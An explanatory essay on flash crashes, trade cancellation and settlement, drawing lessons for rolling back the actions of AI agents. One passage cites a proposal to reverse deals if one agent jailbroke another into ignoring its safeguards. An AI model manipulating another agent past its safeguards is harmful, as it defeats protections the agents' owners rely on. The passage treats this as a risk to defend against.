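# Trade cancellation, price recovery and reversibility: why flash crashes did little lasting damage, and what an economy of AI agents would need

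## From agreed trade to final settlement

A flash crash is a large, very fast price move that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 of them in the next minute and a half. After the close, the exchanges cancelled trades in 286 securities because the prices were absurd. Mary Schapiro, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, gave these figures to Congress five days after the crash in her *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010).

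The two facts together do not establish that flash crashes do little lasting harm because somebody can cancel the bad trades. If that were the reason, it would be bad news for an economy in which AI systems buy, sell and sign contracts for their owners, since no exchange can cancel most of what such systems do. Whether it is the reason depends on what "healed" and "cancelled" mean, and to define those words we need to know what happens to a trade after two parties have agreed on it.

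### One sale at one cent

Leinweber (2011), in *Why we still can't prevent flash crashes*, writes that stock in Accenture, the consulting firm, fell from $40 to one cent during the 2010 flash crash. It regained all of its value within seconds, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025).

Suppose an investor owned 100 of those shares. (The investor and the number are invented, but the price is real.) She had left a stop-loss market order with her broker, an instruction to sell at whatever price is available once the stock falls to a set level. On a normal day there is a buyer a few cents below the last price. That afternoon some of the firms that usually stand ready to buy had withdrawn, and the only bid left was a stub quote. This is an offer to buy at a penny, which a market maker (a firm that quotes prices at which it will buy and sell) posts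 as a placeholder, believing that no order will ever reach it. Her order sold the shares at that price, so she received $1 for what had been worth $4,000 a few minutes earlier. Schapiro thought stub quotes were the likely explanation for the penny prices.

**Execution** occurs when the exchange's computer matches the order with the quote, creating a binding contract, although no shares or money have moved yet. The investor could have withdrawn her order before then, but now neither she nor the buyer can back out alone. The exchange can still intervene, under rules that its members accept as a condition of trading there. It can declare the trade void, which is called cancellation (traders also say "bust" or "break"), or it can make a price adjustment, which lets the trade stand at a different price. On 6 May the exchanges agreed to void trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 per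 cent or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. For a stock whose last trade by then was at $40, this included any sale at $16 or less, such as a sale at one cent.

**Clearing** works out who owes what and guarantees that they will deliver. For US shares, the exchange passes the trade to the National Securities Clearing Corporation, a central counterparty, which means a clearing house that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. The investor's broker now has a claim for one dollar on the clearing house instead of the market maker, and it owes the clearing house the shares. The clearing house then nets the day's trades. If the broker's customers sold 600 Accenture shares and bought 500 at various prices, the broker owes 100 shares and has one cash balance to pay or receive. The penny sale is now only one entry in that calculation. The exchange can still void it,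 but somebody must then remove it from the calculation or book an equal and opposite trade. The buyer and seller have even less freedom than before to back out, because a clearing house couldn't guarantee trades if its members chose which ones to honour.

**Settlement** is the exchange of the asset for the money. In 2010 US share trades settled on the third business day after the trade, so a sale on Thursday 6 May would have settled on Tuesday 11 May. A securities depository moves the shares from one broker's account to another's by a bookkeeping entry, and a payment between banks moves the money the other way. The system's rules set the point at which the transfer becomes final.

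Finality means that from this point nobody can revoke the transfer under the rules of the system that carried it. It is more a legal property than a technical one. An operator can always write another entry in a database, but nobody has the right to have the original entry struck out. In many countries that includes the liquidator of a firm that goes bankrupt an hour later. Finality benefits later buyers. Someone who buys the Accenture shares on Wednesday needs to know that nobody can take them back because of a mistake made the previous Thursday.

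After a transfer becomes final, the parties can still dispute who was in the right. If the penny sale had settled, the investor could have asked the buyer to return the shares, sued, or claimed against her broker for mishandling the order. If she had succeeded, the buyer or the broker would have made a second transfer, and the first would have stayed in the records.

The exchanges could cancel the trades relatively easily that Thursday because no Accenture share had yet left its owner's account. The trades were still only promises, which nobody had to keep for several days.

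### Restoration, reversal and compensation

People use "undo" for at least three different operations.

- **Restoration** brings the earlier state back in full. A writer deletes a paragraph, presses the undo key, and the paragraph is there again before anyone else has seen the gap.
- **Reversal** sends back what an earlier transfer moved, while the earlier one remains on the record. A shop takes back a kettle and refunds the price, and the customer's card statement shows both the purchase and the refund.
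- **Compensation** pays the loser and leaves the act standing. A dry cleaner ruins a coat and pays for it. The coat is still ruined.

Cancelling the penny sale before settlement puts the investor almost back where she started, since she keeps her 100 shares and never receives the dollar. The buyer may not be restored as fully if he has already acted on the trade. Suppose he resold the shares a minute later at $30. That is only 25 per cent below the reference price, so the resale stands, and he has to deliver shares he no longer has. Buying replacements at $40 costs him $4,000, but he received only $3,000 from the resale. Schapiro told Congress that cancellations may cause losses for people who bought during the fall, because they took the risk of a meltdown and then forfeited the reward.

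### Four things that "healed" can mean

People who say a flash crash healed may mean that the price recovered, that the exchange cancelled the trade, that someone compensated the loser, or that no firm's failure spread to others. Several of these happened together on 6 May, so they are easy to confuse, but they help different people.

Because the price recovered, shareholders who did not trade during that half hour lost nothing. The recovery did not help an investor who sold at the bottom. In a sense, it made her sale a loss, because selling Accenture at one cent would have been no mistake if the shares had really been worth one cent.

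Voiding helps people like her only if their price was bad enough. Suppose a second investor's stop-loss order sold 100 shares at $17. That is 57.5 per cent below $40, not quite far enough for the trade to be cancelled, so he receives $1,700 for shares that are soon worth $4,000 again. He ends up worse off than the woman who sold at a penny, whose trade was voided. Only the third kind of healing, a payment from his broker or somebody else, would make him whole, and nobody has a duty to pay him just because the share price recovered. Schapiro distinguished the market's recovery from investors' losses. She called the markets resilient, then turned to the investors who had sold at very unfavourable prices, only some of whose trades the exchanges might cancel.

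A market can recover even when one of its firms does not. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book about autonomous weapons, describes how new software at the trading firm Knight Capital ran out of control for 45 minutes in 2012. Scharre puts the firm's net loss at $460 million, against assets of $365 million. Outside investors supplied cash, and the owners eventually sold the company. The damage stayed largely inside Knight, and the market recovered.

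A detail in Schapiro's testimony suggests that a price recovery can itself limit a crash's damage. More than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on an exchange like ordinary stocks) briefly lost over half their market price on 6 May, but their sponsors reported no significant trouble in managing them. A fund values its holdings using prices at the 4 p.m. close, and by then prices were back to normal. Cancelling trades played no part in that. If the crash had begun at 3:50 p.m., the same funds might have had to value their holdings at crash prices.

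### Who says that cancellation did it?

The claim to test is that markets recovered from flash crashes because exchanges cancelled the trades. It is most likely to appear in works that use the 2010 crash as a warning about autonomous systems.

In Scharre's account, an automatic safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The pause let the markets reset, and they recovered rapidly. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at irrational prices, some as low as a penny and some as high as $100,000. After the close, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, worked with the exchanges to cancel the clearly erroneous ones. Scharre treats cancellation as cleanup and credits circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price moves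 too far too fast, with keeping flash crashes from doing too much damage. He quotes an SEC official, Greg Berman, who said that circuit breakers do not prevent the initial problems but "prevent the consequences from being catastrophic".

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the same crash as a case of automated traders caught in a feedback loop, with about $1 trillion lost in 15 minutes. Its case study does not mention cancelled trades, and the remedy it draws from the episode is the temporary halt in trading. For AI systems in safety-critical areas, it suggests enforced pauses, or a return to previous strategies once behaviour crosses some threshold. Returning to an old strategy changes what an agent does next but does not undo what it has already done.

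An article in Foreign Policy (2018) also credits circuit breakers with managing the risk, and warns that battlefields lack them. Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, similarly told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military".

None of these writers says that cancelling trades made prices recover. They have borrowed the pause from the stock market, but not the cancellation of trades. Circuit breakers, which impose such pauses, don't explain the 2010 recovery well. Schapiro testified that the fall never reached the market-wide thresholds, and regulators introduced breakers for individual stocks only afterwards. A reader could still conclude that the cancellations caused the recovery, because Scharre mentions the two within a few lines of each other and they are easily taken for one event.

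The cancellations can't have directly caused the rebound, because the Dow had rebounded before 2:50 p.m. and the exchanges worked out which trades to cancel as the markets closed, over an hour later. Expecting cancellations may still have changed how traders behaved during the crash, though this could have helped or hurt the recovery, since buyers have less reason to buy at a low price if they expect the trade to be cancelled. Cancelling the worst trades may also have spared some firms losses they could not have absorbed. Establishing either effect would take evidence beyond the order of events.

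### Acts with no settlement stage

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that plans and carries out interactions with the outside world, such as placing a phone call or shopping online, where nobody has specified the possible situations in advance. In an agent economy, many such systems trade and contract with each other on behalf of people and firms.

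Some transactions in an economy of AI agents would pass through all three stages. An agent that sells shares through a broker falls under the same exchange rules as the investor with her stop-loss order. A transfer on a public blockchain executes and settles at the same time, so there are no days in between to cancel it. Many other acts have no settlement stage, because the agent is not promising to deliver something later. When an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the act is complete once the message arrives. The same goes for deleting the only copy of a file, publishing a false statement, or driving a robot arm into a shelf. Accepting a contract is a mixed case, because the acceptance binds at once but the promised delivery may be weeks away.

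Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", tools that would void or reverse an agent's actions, and point out that banks can already void fraudulent transactions. In one of their examples, two users let their agents trade on condition that the deal be reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other, or manipulated it into ignoring its safeguards. This resembles a private version of the exchanges' rule on erroneous trades, and it suits things that can be returned, such as money. They also list leaks of sensitive information among the unintended actions that a rollback might address, but it is harder to see how this would work, because someone who has read a customer list still knows what is in it. They see no way to undo physical harm caused by an agent operating a robot, and suggest preventing such harm altogether or paying compensation.

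## What brought prices back on 6 May 2010

The exchanges cancelled trades too late for the cancellations themselves to have lifted prices, but the expectation of cancellations might have. Professional traders knew that exchanges sometimes cancel trades at absurd prices, and some may have kept buying because they assumed their worst mistakes would be cancelled. Testing this requires knowing where the buying began, how much the exchanges cancelled, and what traders were worried about while prices fell.

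Much of the evidence comes from the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Their first reconstruction, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), appeared twelve days after the crash. CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, published *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) even earlier. CME Group was defending its own market, but its times for the E-mini agree with the regulators'.

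### The crash and the cancellations on one clock

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:40 p.m. | The E-mini trades at 1,113 |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056, and trading in it pauses for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low of 9,873 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at one cent, and does so for about seven seconds |
| About 2:48:30 | The Dow is back at 10,416, up 543 points |
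| 2:53 | The E-mini trades at 1,118, above its 2:40 price |
| 2:57:08 | Sotheby's, the auction house, trades at $99,999.9999 a share |
| 3:00 | The Dow is 463 points down on the day |
| 4:00 | Markets close, and exchange officials work out a common standard for cancelling trades |

The rebound was uneven, and at 2:50 the Dow was down again at 10,232, but most of the disruption was over by 3:00. The Dow closed 348 points lower than the day before, though it had lost 161 points by 2:00, before the crash began.

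Some securities still traded at absurd prices after the market as a whole had stopped falling. The Vanguard Total Stock Market fund, which tracks roughly the whole US market, traded at 15 cents at 2:55:32, more than eight minutes after the Dow's low.

### From the pause to the rebound

The recovery began in the E-mini. At 2:45:27 several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts within half a second, and the price dropped 12.75 points. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. There were stop orders at lower prices, and each one triggered would have pushed the price towards the next.

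CME runs software called Stop Logic to prevent such cascades. It pauses trading for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change or withdraw orders. If no trade is possible within six points of the last one by then, the pause lasts another five seconds. On 6 May the first five seconds were enough. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, when 1,753 contracts changed hands at 1,056.75, and the price rose from there.

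Scharre credits this pause with letting the markets reset, and the timing supports him. CFTC and SEC staff also found that the order book, which had held far more sell orders than buy orders, came roughly into balance. But several of the most active traders told the staff that they had stopped trading within seconds of the pause and returned only later, so the pause also drove some traders away. The E-mini was also 5 per cent cheaper than it had been five minutes earlier, which was a reason to buy with or without a pause. Because the pause and the low came in the same second, the record of that afternoon is not enough to separate the effect of the pause from that of the lower price.

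It is clearer who did the buying. According to *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of trading accounts in the E-mini, high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, trading in great volume but holding very little. Opportunistic traders took on the contracts that others were unloading, but only at a steep discount. Fundamental buyers, who buy to hold, then pushed the price up. The usual intermediaries did not lead the recovery. CFTC staff identified six accounts that routinely stood ready to both buy and sell, and their share of trading fell from about 50 per cent before the crash to 46 per cent at the pause and 41 per cent by 3:00.

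Prices rose despite continued heavy selling because enough other people now wanted to buy at those prices. From 2:30 to 2:45, the ten largest net sellers sold 72,186 more contracts than they bought. From 2:46 to 3:00, as the price rose, the ten largest net sellers in that period sold 67,544 more than they bought. One large trader, which was hedging and only sold, continued until about 2:51.

Arbitrage then carried the recovery from futures to shares. Suppose the futures price implies that the S&P 500 is worth 1,080, but the shares in the index cost only 1,070. A trader can buy the shares, sell the futures, and earn the ten-point difference when the two prices meet. Buying the shares pushes their price up towards that of the futures. Schapiro described this mechanism to Congress, but cautioned that futures moving first does not prove that the crash was triggered there. The order of events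 is easier to interpret for the recovery. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 turned upwards at almost the same moment as the E-mini, by CME Group's figures, and the Dow followed about a minute and a half later.

Arbitrage of this kind works on whole indexes, and some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15 and Accenture at 2:47:54. CME Group blames mismatched rules. The New York Stock Exchange had switched both shares to a slow, partly manual mode, and orders went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. The regulators had not decided whether the slow mode made things worse or helped by attracting buyers. Accenture's normal price had not vanished entirely, because the share traded at one cent and at more than $30 within the same second. It recovered as ordinary bids reappeared above the stub quotes.

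From 2:45 to 3:00, traders exchanged about 594,000 E-mini contracts. CME Group cancelled none of these trades, and nobody disputed any. Stock exchanges did cancel some trades, but none in the thirty companies in the Dow. The Dow's rebound, like the futures rally before it, therefore consisted entirely of trades that stood.

### How much the exchanges cancelled

The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. (Schapiro's figure of 286 securities was an early count.) The shares involved were worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices.

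Some of these trades took place before 2:40 or after 3:00. Within those 20 minutes, the period that the common standard covered, the CFTC and SEC figures add up to 18,251 cancelled trades in shares worth $181.4 million at 2:40 prices. US markets executed about 7.3 million trades in the same period, worth about $56 billion at the prices people paid. The exchanges therefore cancelled about one trade in 400, or roughly 0.3 per cent by value, though the two dollar figures are not quite comparable because they use different prices.

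Exchange-traded funds accounted for 227 of the 326 securities with cancelled trades, and only 12 of the 326 belonged to the S&P 500. The New York Stock Exchange handled more than a million trades in those 20 minutes and cancelled none, probably because its slow mode had prevented trades at absurd prices.

Another 87,126 trades went through at between 10 and 60 per cent below the 2:40 price, and they stood because they fell short of the 60 per cent threshold for cancellation. Based on the dollar totals that regulators published for each price band, the sellers received between $107 million and $210 million less than the same shares would have fetched at 2:40. Little of that loss can reflect bad news about the companies, since the Dow at 3:00 was within half a per cent of its level at 2:42.

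Procter & Gamble, for example, fell 36 per cent to $39.37 and was back above $60 about a minute later. Anyone who sold 100 shares at the bottom got over $2,000 less than if they had waited, and had no claim to a cancellation. They might have had one on a quieter day, because exchanges typically cancel trades that are 10 to 20 per cent off when an error affects only one or a few securities. On 6 May, the exchanges set the threshold at 60 per cent because the disruption was so wide.

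Prices recovered even though many bad trades were never cancelled, so cancellation probably did not cause the recovery. Thousands of sellers lost money on the trades that stood.

### Were buyers counting on cancellation?

Buyers came back first to the E-mini futures, where no trade was at a price extreme enough to be cancelled. In the securities with the most extreme prices, orders kept executing against stub quotes for more than ten minutes after the futures began to recover, and one iShares fund traded at a hundredth of a cent at 2:58:14. If traders had bought because they expected the exchanges to cancel mistakes, buying should have been strongest in those securities, where cancellation was most likely.

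Cancellation also gives nobody a direct reason to bid for a falling share, since anyone who buys one cheaply wants the trade to stand. It does protect a buyer who pays far too much, and it may reassure a broker that a customer who sells at a penny a share won't be ruined. That reassurance may have kept some people trading.

The prospect of cancelled trades could give professional firms a reason to leave the market. The CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (September 2010), lists what trading firms said they had considered as prices fell. One consideration, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, was that exchanges might cancel trades and leave a firm "inadvertently long or short on one side of the market". The buyer who resold his one-cent Accenture shares at $30 would have been left short in this way.

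The firms also wondered whether the prices they saw were data errors, whether they were about to breach their own risk limits, and whether their computers could cope with the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. In response, some firms widened the gap between their bids and offers, some offered to trade less, and some stopped bidding altogether.

The firms gave these explanations after the event, and they do not establish how much the fear of cancellation, which may have been minor, mattered relative to the other fears. Still, the firms said directly that the prospect of cancellation discouraged them from staying in the market, while the argument that it encouraged them to stay rests on conjecture.

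Uncertainty about the rule probably made the fear worse. At 2:46 nobody trading shares could know which trades the exchanges would cancel, because the exchanges had not yet set the threshold. A purchase at 25 per cent below the 2:40 price stood under the 60 per cent threshold they later chose, but might have been cancelled under the usual one. In the E-mini, CME's existing rules meant that it would not normally review trades within six points of the prevailing price. Stop Logic used the same six points, so a buyer at 2:45:33 could be fairly confident of keeping the contract. That may have helped buyers return there first, although the E-mini also had far more trading than any stock fund and often moves before shares do.

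### Whose losses disappeared

Cancellation mattered a great deal to the people in those 20,761 trades because it decided which of them bore the loss. In 7,416 of the trades the price was below five cents, which the CFTC and SEC staff took to mean that a market order had hit a stub quote. Cancelling these trades returned the shares to the sellers and took away the market makers' windfall.

Many of the sellers were ordinary investors. Their orders often go through internalizers, firms that fill small investors' orders in-house or pass them on to the market. According to a passage of the final report quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, internalizers sold almost half of all the shares in cancelled trades, and the agencies concluded that retail customers' orders probably accounted for at least half. Internalizers also made many of the short sales, meaning sales of borrowed shares, that had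 first looked like speculators attacking the market. In these cases the internalizer sold in its own name before taking the shares from a customer who owned them. The preliminary report had found that short sales made up 70 to 90 per cent of the trades at under five cents during the worst ten minutes.

The largest potential losses, though, were probably those of people who had bought too high. Between 2:40 and 3:00, buyers in 1,205 trades at more than 90 per cent above the 2:40 price agreed to pay $457 million for about 268,000 shares. If those shares were worth $36 each, the average across all the trades cancelled in that period, the buyers were getting about $10 million of stock. The $212.4 million figure hides almost all of this overpayment because it values the cancelled trades at 2:40 prices.

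The difference is close to what Knight Capital lost in 2012, a loss the firm could not survive on its own. Whether it would have bankrupted any firm in 2010 depends on how many firms would have shared it. If cancellation prevented lasting harm to the market that day, it most likely did so by preventing a firm from failing to pay long after prices had recovered.

For shares, the payment records do not show whether every firm could have paid if the worst trades had stood. Members of the clearing houses met all their obligations on time on Friday morning, but the exchanges had been cancelling those trades since the evening before. The cancellations also delayed the National Securities Clearing Corporation's end-of-day processing, which had to wait for late data from the exchanges.

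Futures are the better comparison. CME's clearing house collected about $4.1 billion across all its contracts that day from members whose positions had lost money, and paid it to those whose positions had gained. Traders who had sold the E-mini near 1,056 bore their losses in full, and every payment arrived on time.

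## Crashes in which most trades stood

The E-mini recovered in May 2010 without any cancelled trades, but that is only one case. If markets recovered because exchanges cancelled trades, prices should have recovered slowly or not at all in crashes where few trades were cancelled. Five later crashes allow a rough comparison, though the figures for the yen and Nordic shares are approximate.

| Crash | Size of the move | Recovery | Trades cancelled or repriced | Who lost |
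|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Ten-year yield fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in six minutes | Back at 1.99% five minutes later | None on the main dealer and futures platforms | Those who bought near the peak in prices |
| US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | Over 20% of S&P 500 companies traded more than 10% below their last close | Partial: the index closed about 4% down | Total not known | Investors who sold near the open, some of them through stop orders |
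| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | About 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds | About three-quarters of the fall within 13 minutes | Some, often by private agreement | No major institution lost much; clients with stop orders sold low |
| Yen, 3 January 2019 | Dollar fell about 4% against the yen within minutes | Much of it within minutes | Total not known | Investors who had borrowed to bet against the yen |
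| Nordic shares, 2 May 2022 | Stockholm's main index fell about 8% within five minutes | Most of it within minutes | The Stockholm exchange let the trades stand | Citigroup, about $50 million, and others who sold low |

### Treasuries: no cancellations and no pause

A Treasury note pays fixed sums, so its yield falls when its price rises. In the crash of October 2014, yields plunged and prices spiked. The crash had no obvious cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news came out between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., when the yield fell by 0.16 percentage points and then regained 0.13.

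*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015), by staff at five US agencies, reconstructs those twelve minutes. On the platforms the staff analysed, nobody cancelled or repriced any trade. The platforms for trading the notes had no circuit breakers at the time, and the futures exchange did not halt trading. Prices recovered without cancellations or halts, the two remedies people usually credit.

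Trading never stopped. Volume reached six to ten times its normal level, while the quantity on offer at any moment fell to about a fifth of its average. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money almost entirely by algorithm, offered smaller amounts but kept the gap between their bids and offers narrow. The banks widened theirs and for a while offered almost no notes for sale.

Some traders still lost money when the price reversed. A buyer of $100 million of ten-year notes at 1.86 per cent, a large but not unusual trade, was down by over $1 million five minutes later. The agencies had no data on dealers' trades with their own customers, so a few of those trades may have been cancelled privately, but such cancellations could hardly have moved prices on the main platforms within minutes.

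### Sterling: cancellation by private agreement

The pound fell from $1.26 to $1.1491 just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016. By 00:20 it had settled about 2.2 per cent below where it started. A group of central banks investigated the fall, and the Bank for International Settlements published the group's account as *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017).

Currency trading has no central exchange that could void a trade for everyone. Traders later cancelled or repriced some of the worst trades, often because two firms agreed to or a particular contract allowed it. They could not agree on how low the pound had gone, and some feared that discussing it with competitors would break competition rules.

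The exact low mattered because of barrier options, which come into force or lapse when a price touches a set level. Suppose an option protected a company but lapsed if the pound touched $1.15. One trade at $1.1491 could end that protection, and the rebound a few seconds later would not restore it.

The fall may have ended because few forced sellers were left. Banks that had sold options needed to sell more pounds as the price dropped to keep their risk steady, and customers' stop orders added to the selling. From the positions of twelve large dealers, the investigators estimated that the two together could have led to up to £3.5 billion of sales. Very little of that selling remained at the prices where the pound began to recover. Only about £2 billion changed hands on the two main platforms in the ten minutes around the crash.

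Trading pauses may have done harm here. The futures exchange paused at 00:07:15, when the pound stood at $1.24, and dealers' quotes in the main market widened at the same moment. The investigators could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the sharp fall just before it. But many automated dealers use futures prices to set their own quotes, and the exchange stayed shut or stuck at its price limit for much of the crash. The pause also came less than halfway through the fall, whereas the one in 2010 came at the bottom.

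The sterling market suffered little lasting damage. Quotes were back to normal by the time trading resumed after the weekend, although several retail brokers demanded more collateral from customers in the following weeks.

### Shares that stayed down

Before US exchanges opened on 24 August 2015, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was already more than 5 per cent below its previous close, and the E-mini futures contract had hit its 5 per cent limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). In the first 15 minutes of trading, over 40 per cent of Nasdaq-100 companies traded more than 10 per cent down. The CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) reports that some observers blamed investors' stop orders.

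By then US exchanges had automatic trading pauses for individual securities, which regulators had introduced after 2010. The pauses triggered repeatedly, many of them in exchange-traded funds. Some funds still traded far below the value of the shares they held, SEC chair Mary Jo White told investors' representatives in remarks published in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

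The fund company Vanguard reviewed that day's trades to see whether investors should have received different prices. Business Recorder reported that these investors had no recourse, because the exchanges had to hear about a bad price within 30 minutes. An investor who didn't check her account until lunchtime could therefore be too late. In 2010, some sellers had been unable to get their trades cancelled for a different reason, which was that their prices were not bad enough.

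This crash is also the hardest of the five to call an error, because part of the morning's fall was a response to news and nobody can say exactly how much. Share prices had been falling around the world, and US shares ended the day well down.

The Nordic crash was much more clearly a mistake. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls stopped much of it, and the trader withdrew the rest after about $1.4 billion of shares had been sold across Europe. Because the trades stood, the bank paid for its own error. British regulators also fined it £61.6 million in 2024. Investors who had made no mistake also sold at bad prices when the fall triggered their stop orders.

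The yen jumped during a Japanese holiday, in the quiet period between New York's close and Tokyo's opening. Like sterling, it trades mostly between pairs of firms, so no exchange could have cancelled trades across the market.

Five crashes in different markets are too few to measure how much cancellation helps.

### The falls that nobody calls flash crashes

These five crashes are famous partly because prices recovered. When a price falls just as fast and stays down, people call it a reaction to news or the start of a bear market instead of a flash crash. The claim that prices recover after flash crashes is therefore partly true by definition.

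On 15 January 2015 Switzerland's central bank stopped holding the franc down against the euro, and the franc rose by about 41 per cent in 20 minutes. It lost over 60 per cent of that rise in the next 20 minutes, partly because the central bank began trading within a price range, which gave other traders the confidence to return. The rest of the rise remained. Whether this counts as a flash crash depends on the definition, because the move was fast and much of it reversed, but it had a real cause.

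The central banks that studied sterling worried about the opposite case, a crash that has no good reason behind it but doesn't correct itself. Prices might then settle at a level unrelated to value. The banks could not tell from their list of past crashes how likely this is, because the list might have left out such events.

A fairer test starts with every sudden move, whatever happened next, and then counts how many reversed.

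### How often sudden moves reverse

Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, searched for sudden trends in six heavily traded futures contracts: the euro, crude oil, the S&P 500, gold, corn and ten-year Treasuries. Most of their data ran from 2012 to 2017. The standard model they started from treats a price change over a short time as the sum of a trend, random fluctuation and occasional jumps:

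dX = μ dt + σ dW + dJ

Here X is the logarithm of the price, μ the trend or "drift", σ the size of the random fluctuations W, and J the jumps. Over short periods the trend is normally too small to see. In a period 100 times shorter, the trend's contribution is 100 times smaller, but the typical random movement is only 10 times smaller. A drift burst is a few minutes in which the trend is strong enough to see despite the random movement.

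Every five seconds, the researchers estimated the recent trend, giving most weight to the last five minutes, and divided it by an estimate of the random fluctuations. A ratio far from zero marked a burst. With a threshold of 4.5 they found 2,101 bursts. In 1,498 of these, or 71 per cent, the price moved the other way over the following five minutes. (They describe the proportion as roughly two thirds.)

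That is well above the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, but prices may have moved back only a little. When the S&P 500 contract had a downward burst, it lost 0.37 per cent on average in five minutes and regained 0.08 per cent, about a fifth of the fall, in the next five. The method may also slightly favour reversals, because Christensen and colleagues dated each burst to the moment when the ratio peaked, and a trend is likely to weaken after that.

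Even so, the count includes the 603 bursts that did not reverse. Excluding them from the definition of a flash crash would guarantee that prices had started to recover in every flash crash.

Two other studies looked at much shorter events in single stocks. An ultrafast extreme event is a price move of at least 0.8 per cent in one direction, over about ten trades or more, within a second and a half. The definition makes no mention of recovery. To measure that separately, the researchers calculated what fraction of the move had reversed after each later trade:

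recovery after n trades = (S_end − S_n) / (S_end − S_start)

If a share drops from $100 to $99 and later trades at $99.80, the recovery is 0.8. If it still trades at $99, the recovery is zero.

*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) found 5,529 mini flash crashes in S&P 500 shares during 2007 and 2008. About a quarter had almost recovered after one trade. But fewer than 40 per cent recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30 per cent had regained less than a fifth of the move. Many occurred in bank shares at the height of the financial crisis, so some prices may have stayed down because the news was bad.

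Recoveries were similarly split in later years. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found 526 events among 100 actively traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 among 100 such stocks in 2021. Most prices stayed at the extreme at first, and the next 50 to 100 trades determined whether they recovered almost fully or only in part. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, an unusual day when investors who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back.

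None of these studies tracked cancelled trades, but a recovery within one trade or five minutes, like the one in 2010, is probably too quick for cancellation to have caused it. Partial recovery is common among events chosen only for the speed of the price move, and full recovery is much less reliable than the famous crashes suggest.

### A simulated market that recovers by itself

A simulation can show whether trading alone is enough for a price to recover, because its designers know every rule in it. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, and with no way to cancel a trade once it has executed.

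Some slow traders follow the trend and others follow value. The second group's orders depend on the gap between what the asset is worth, F, and its last price, P:

order = 0.04 × (F − P) + a random amount

They tend to buy when the price is below value, and they buy more as the gap grows. Slow traders switch between the two strategies depending on which has been more profitable.

A fast trader enters only when the last price change exceeds her personal threshold, and then buys or sells with equal probability. This rule helps to produce both the crash and the recovery. Suppose only four fast traders are active. The chance that at least three of them are selling is 31 per cent, so sell orders often far outnumber buy orders. If that happens while the gap between bids and offers is wide, the price can plunge. The plunge exceeds many more traders' thresholds, which brings them into the market.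 With 40 active, the chance that at least 30 are selling is about one in a thousand, so buyers and sellers roughly balance and the price recovers.

Fast traders in the simulation also withdraw unfilled orders after one round of trading, which represents a minute. Researchers call this "order cancellation", and it removes only offers that nobody has accepted. It helps prices recover by clearing old orders placed at crash prices. When Jacob Leal and colleagues made fast traders leave their orders in place for 20 rounds, crashes fell from 8.8 to 1 per simulation, but their average length rose from 14 to 24 minutes.

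These durations are capped because the researchers counted a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash only if the price recovered within 30 minutes. This rule excludes slower recoveries, so the selection problem exists even inside the simulation.

Recovery may also be easier in the model than in practice. The number of traders is fixed, so none go bankrupt and leave the market. They know the asset's true value throughout the crash, which real traders rarely do.

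### What buyers need before they return

A falling price attracts buyers only if somebody has money to spend and is willing to risk it. Christensen and colleagues explain the rebound with a 1988 model by the economists Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller, in which market makers demand a profit for buying from someone in a hurry:

μ/σ = s γ σ P₀ / (1 + M)

The left side is the return market makers expect for each unit of risk. It rises with the size of the order, s, their dislike of risk, γ, the riskiness of the price, σ, and the starting price, P₀. It falls as the number of competing market makers, M, rises. If nine compete and five leave, 1 + M drops from ten to five and the required return doubles. The price must then fall further before the remaining four will buy, and they earn that return when it rebounds.

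The S&P 500 data fit this account. Among the steepest quarter of downward bursts, the average rebound was 0.43 per cent after those with the heaviest trading and 0.14 per cent after those with the lightest.

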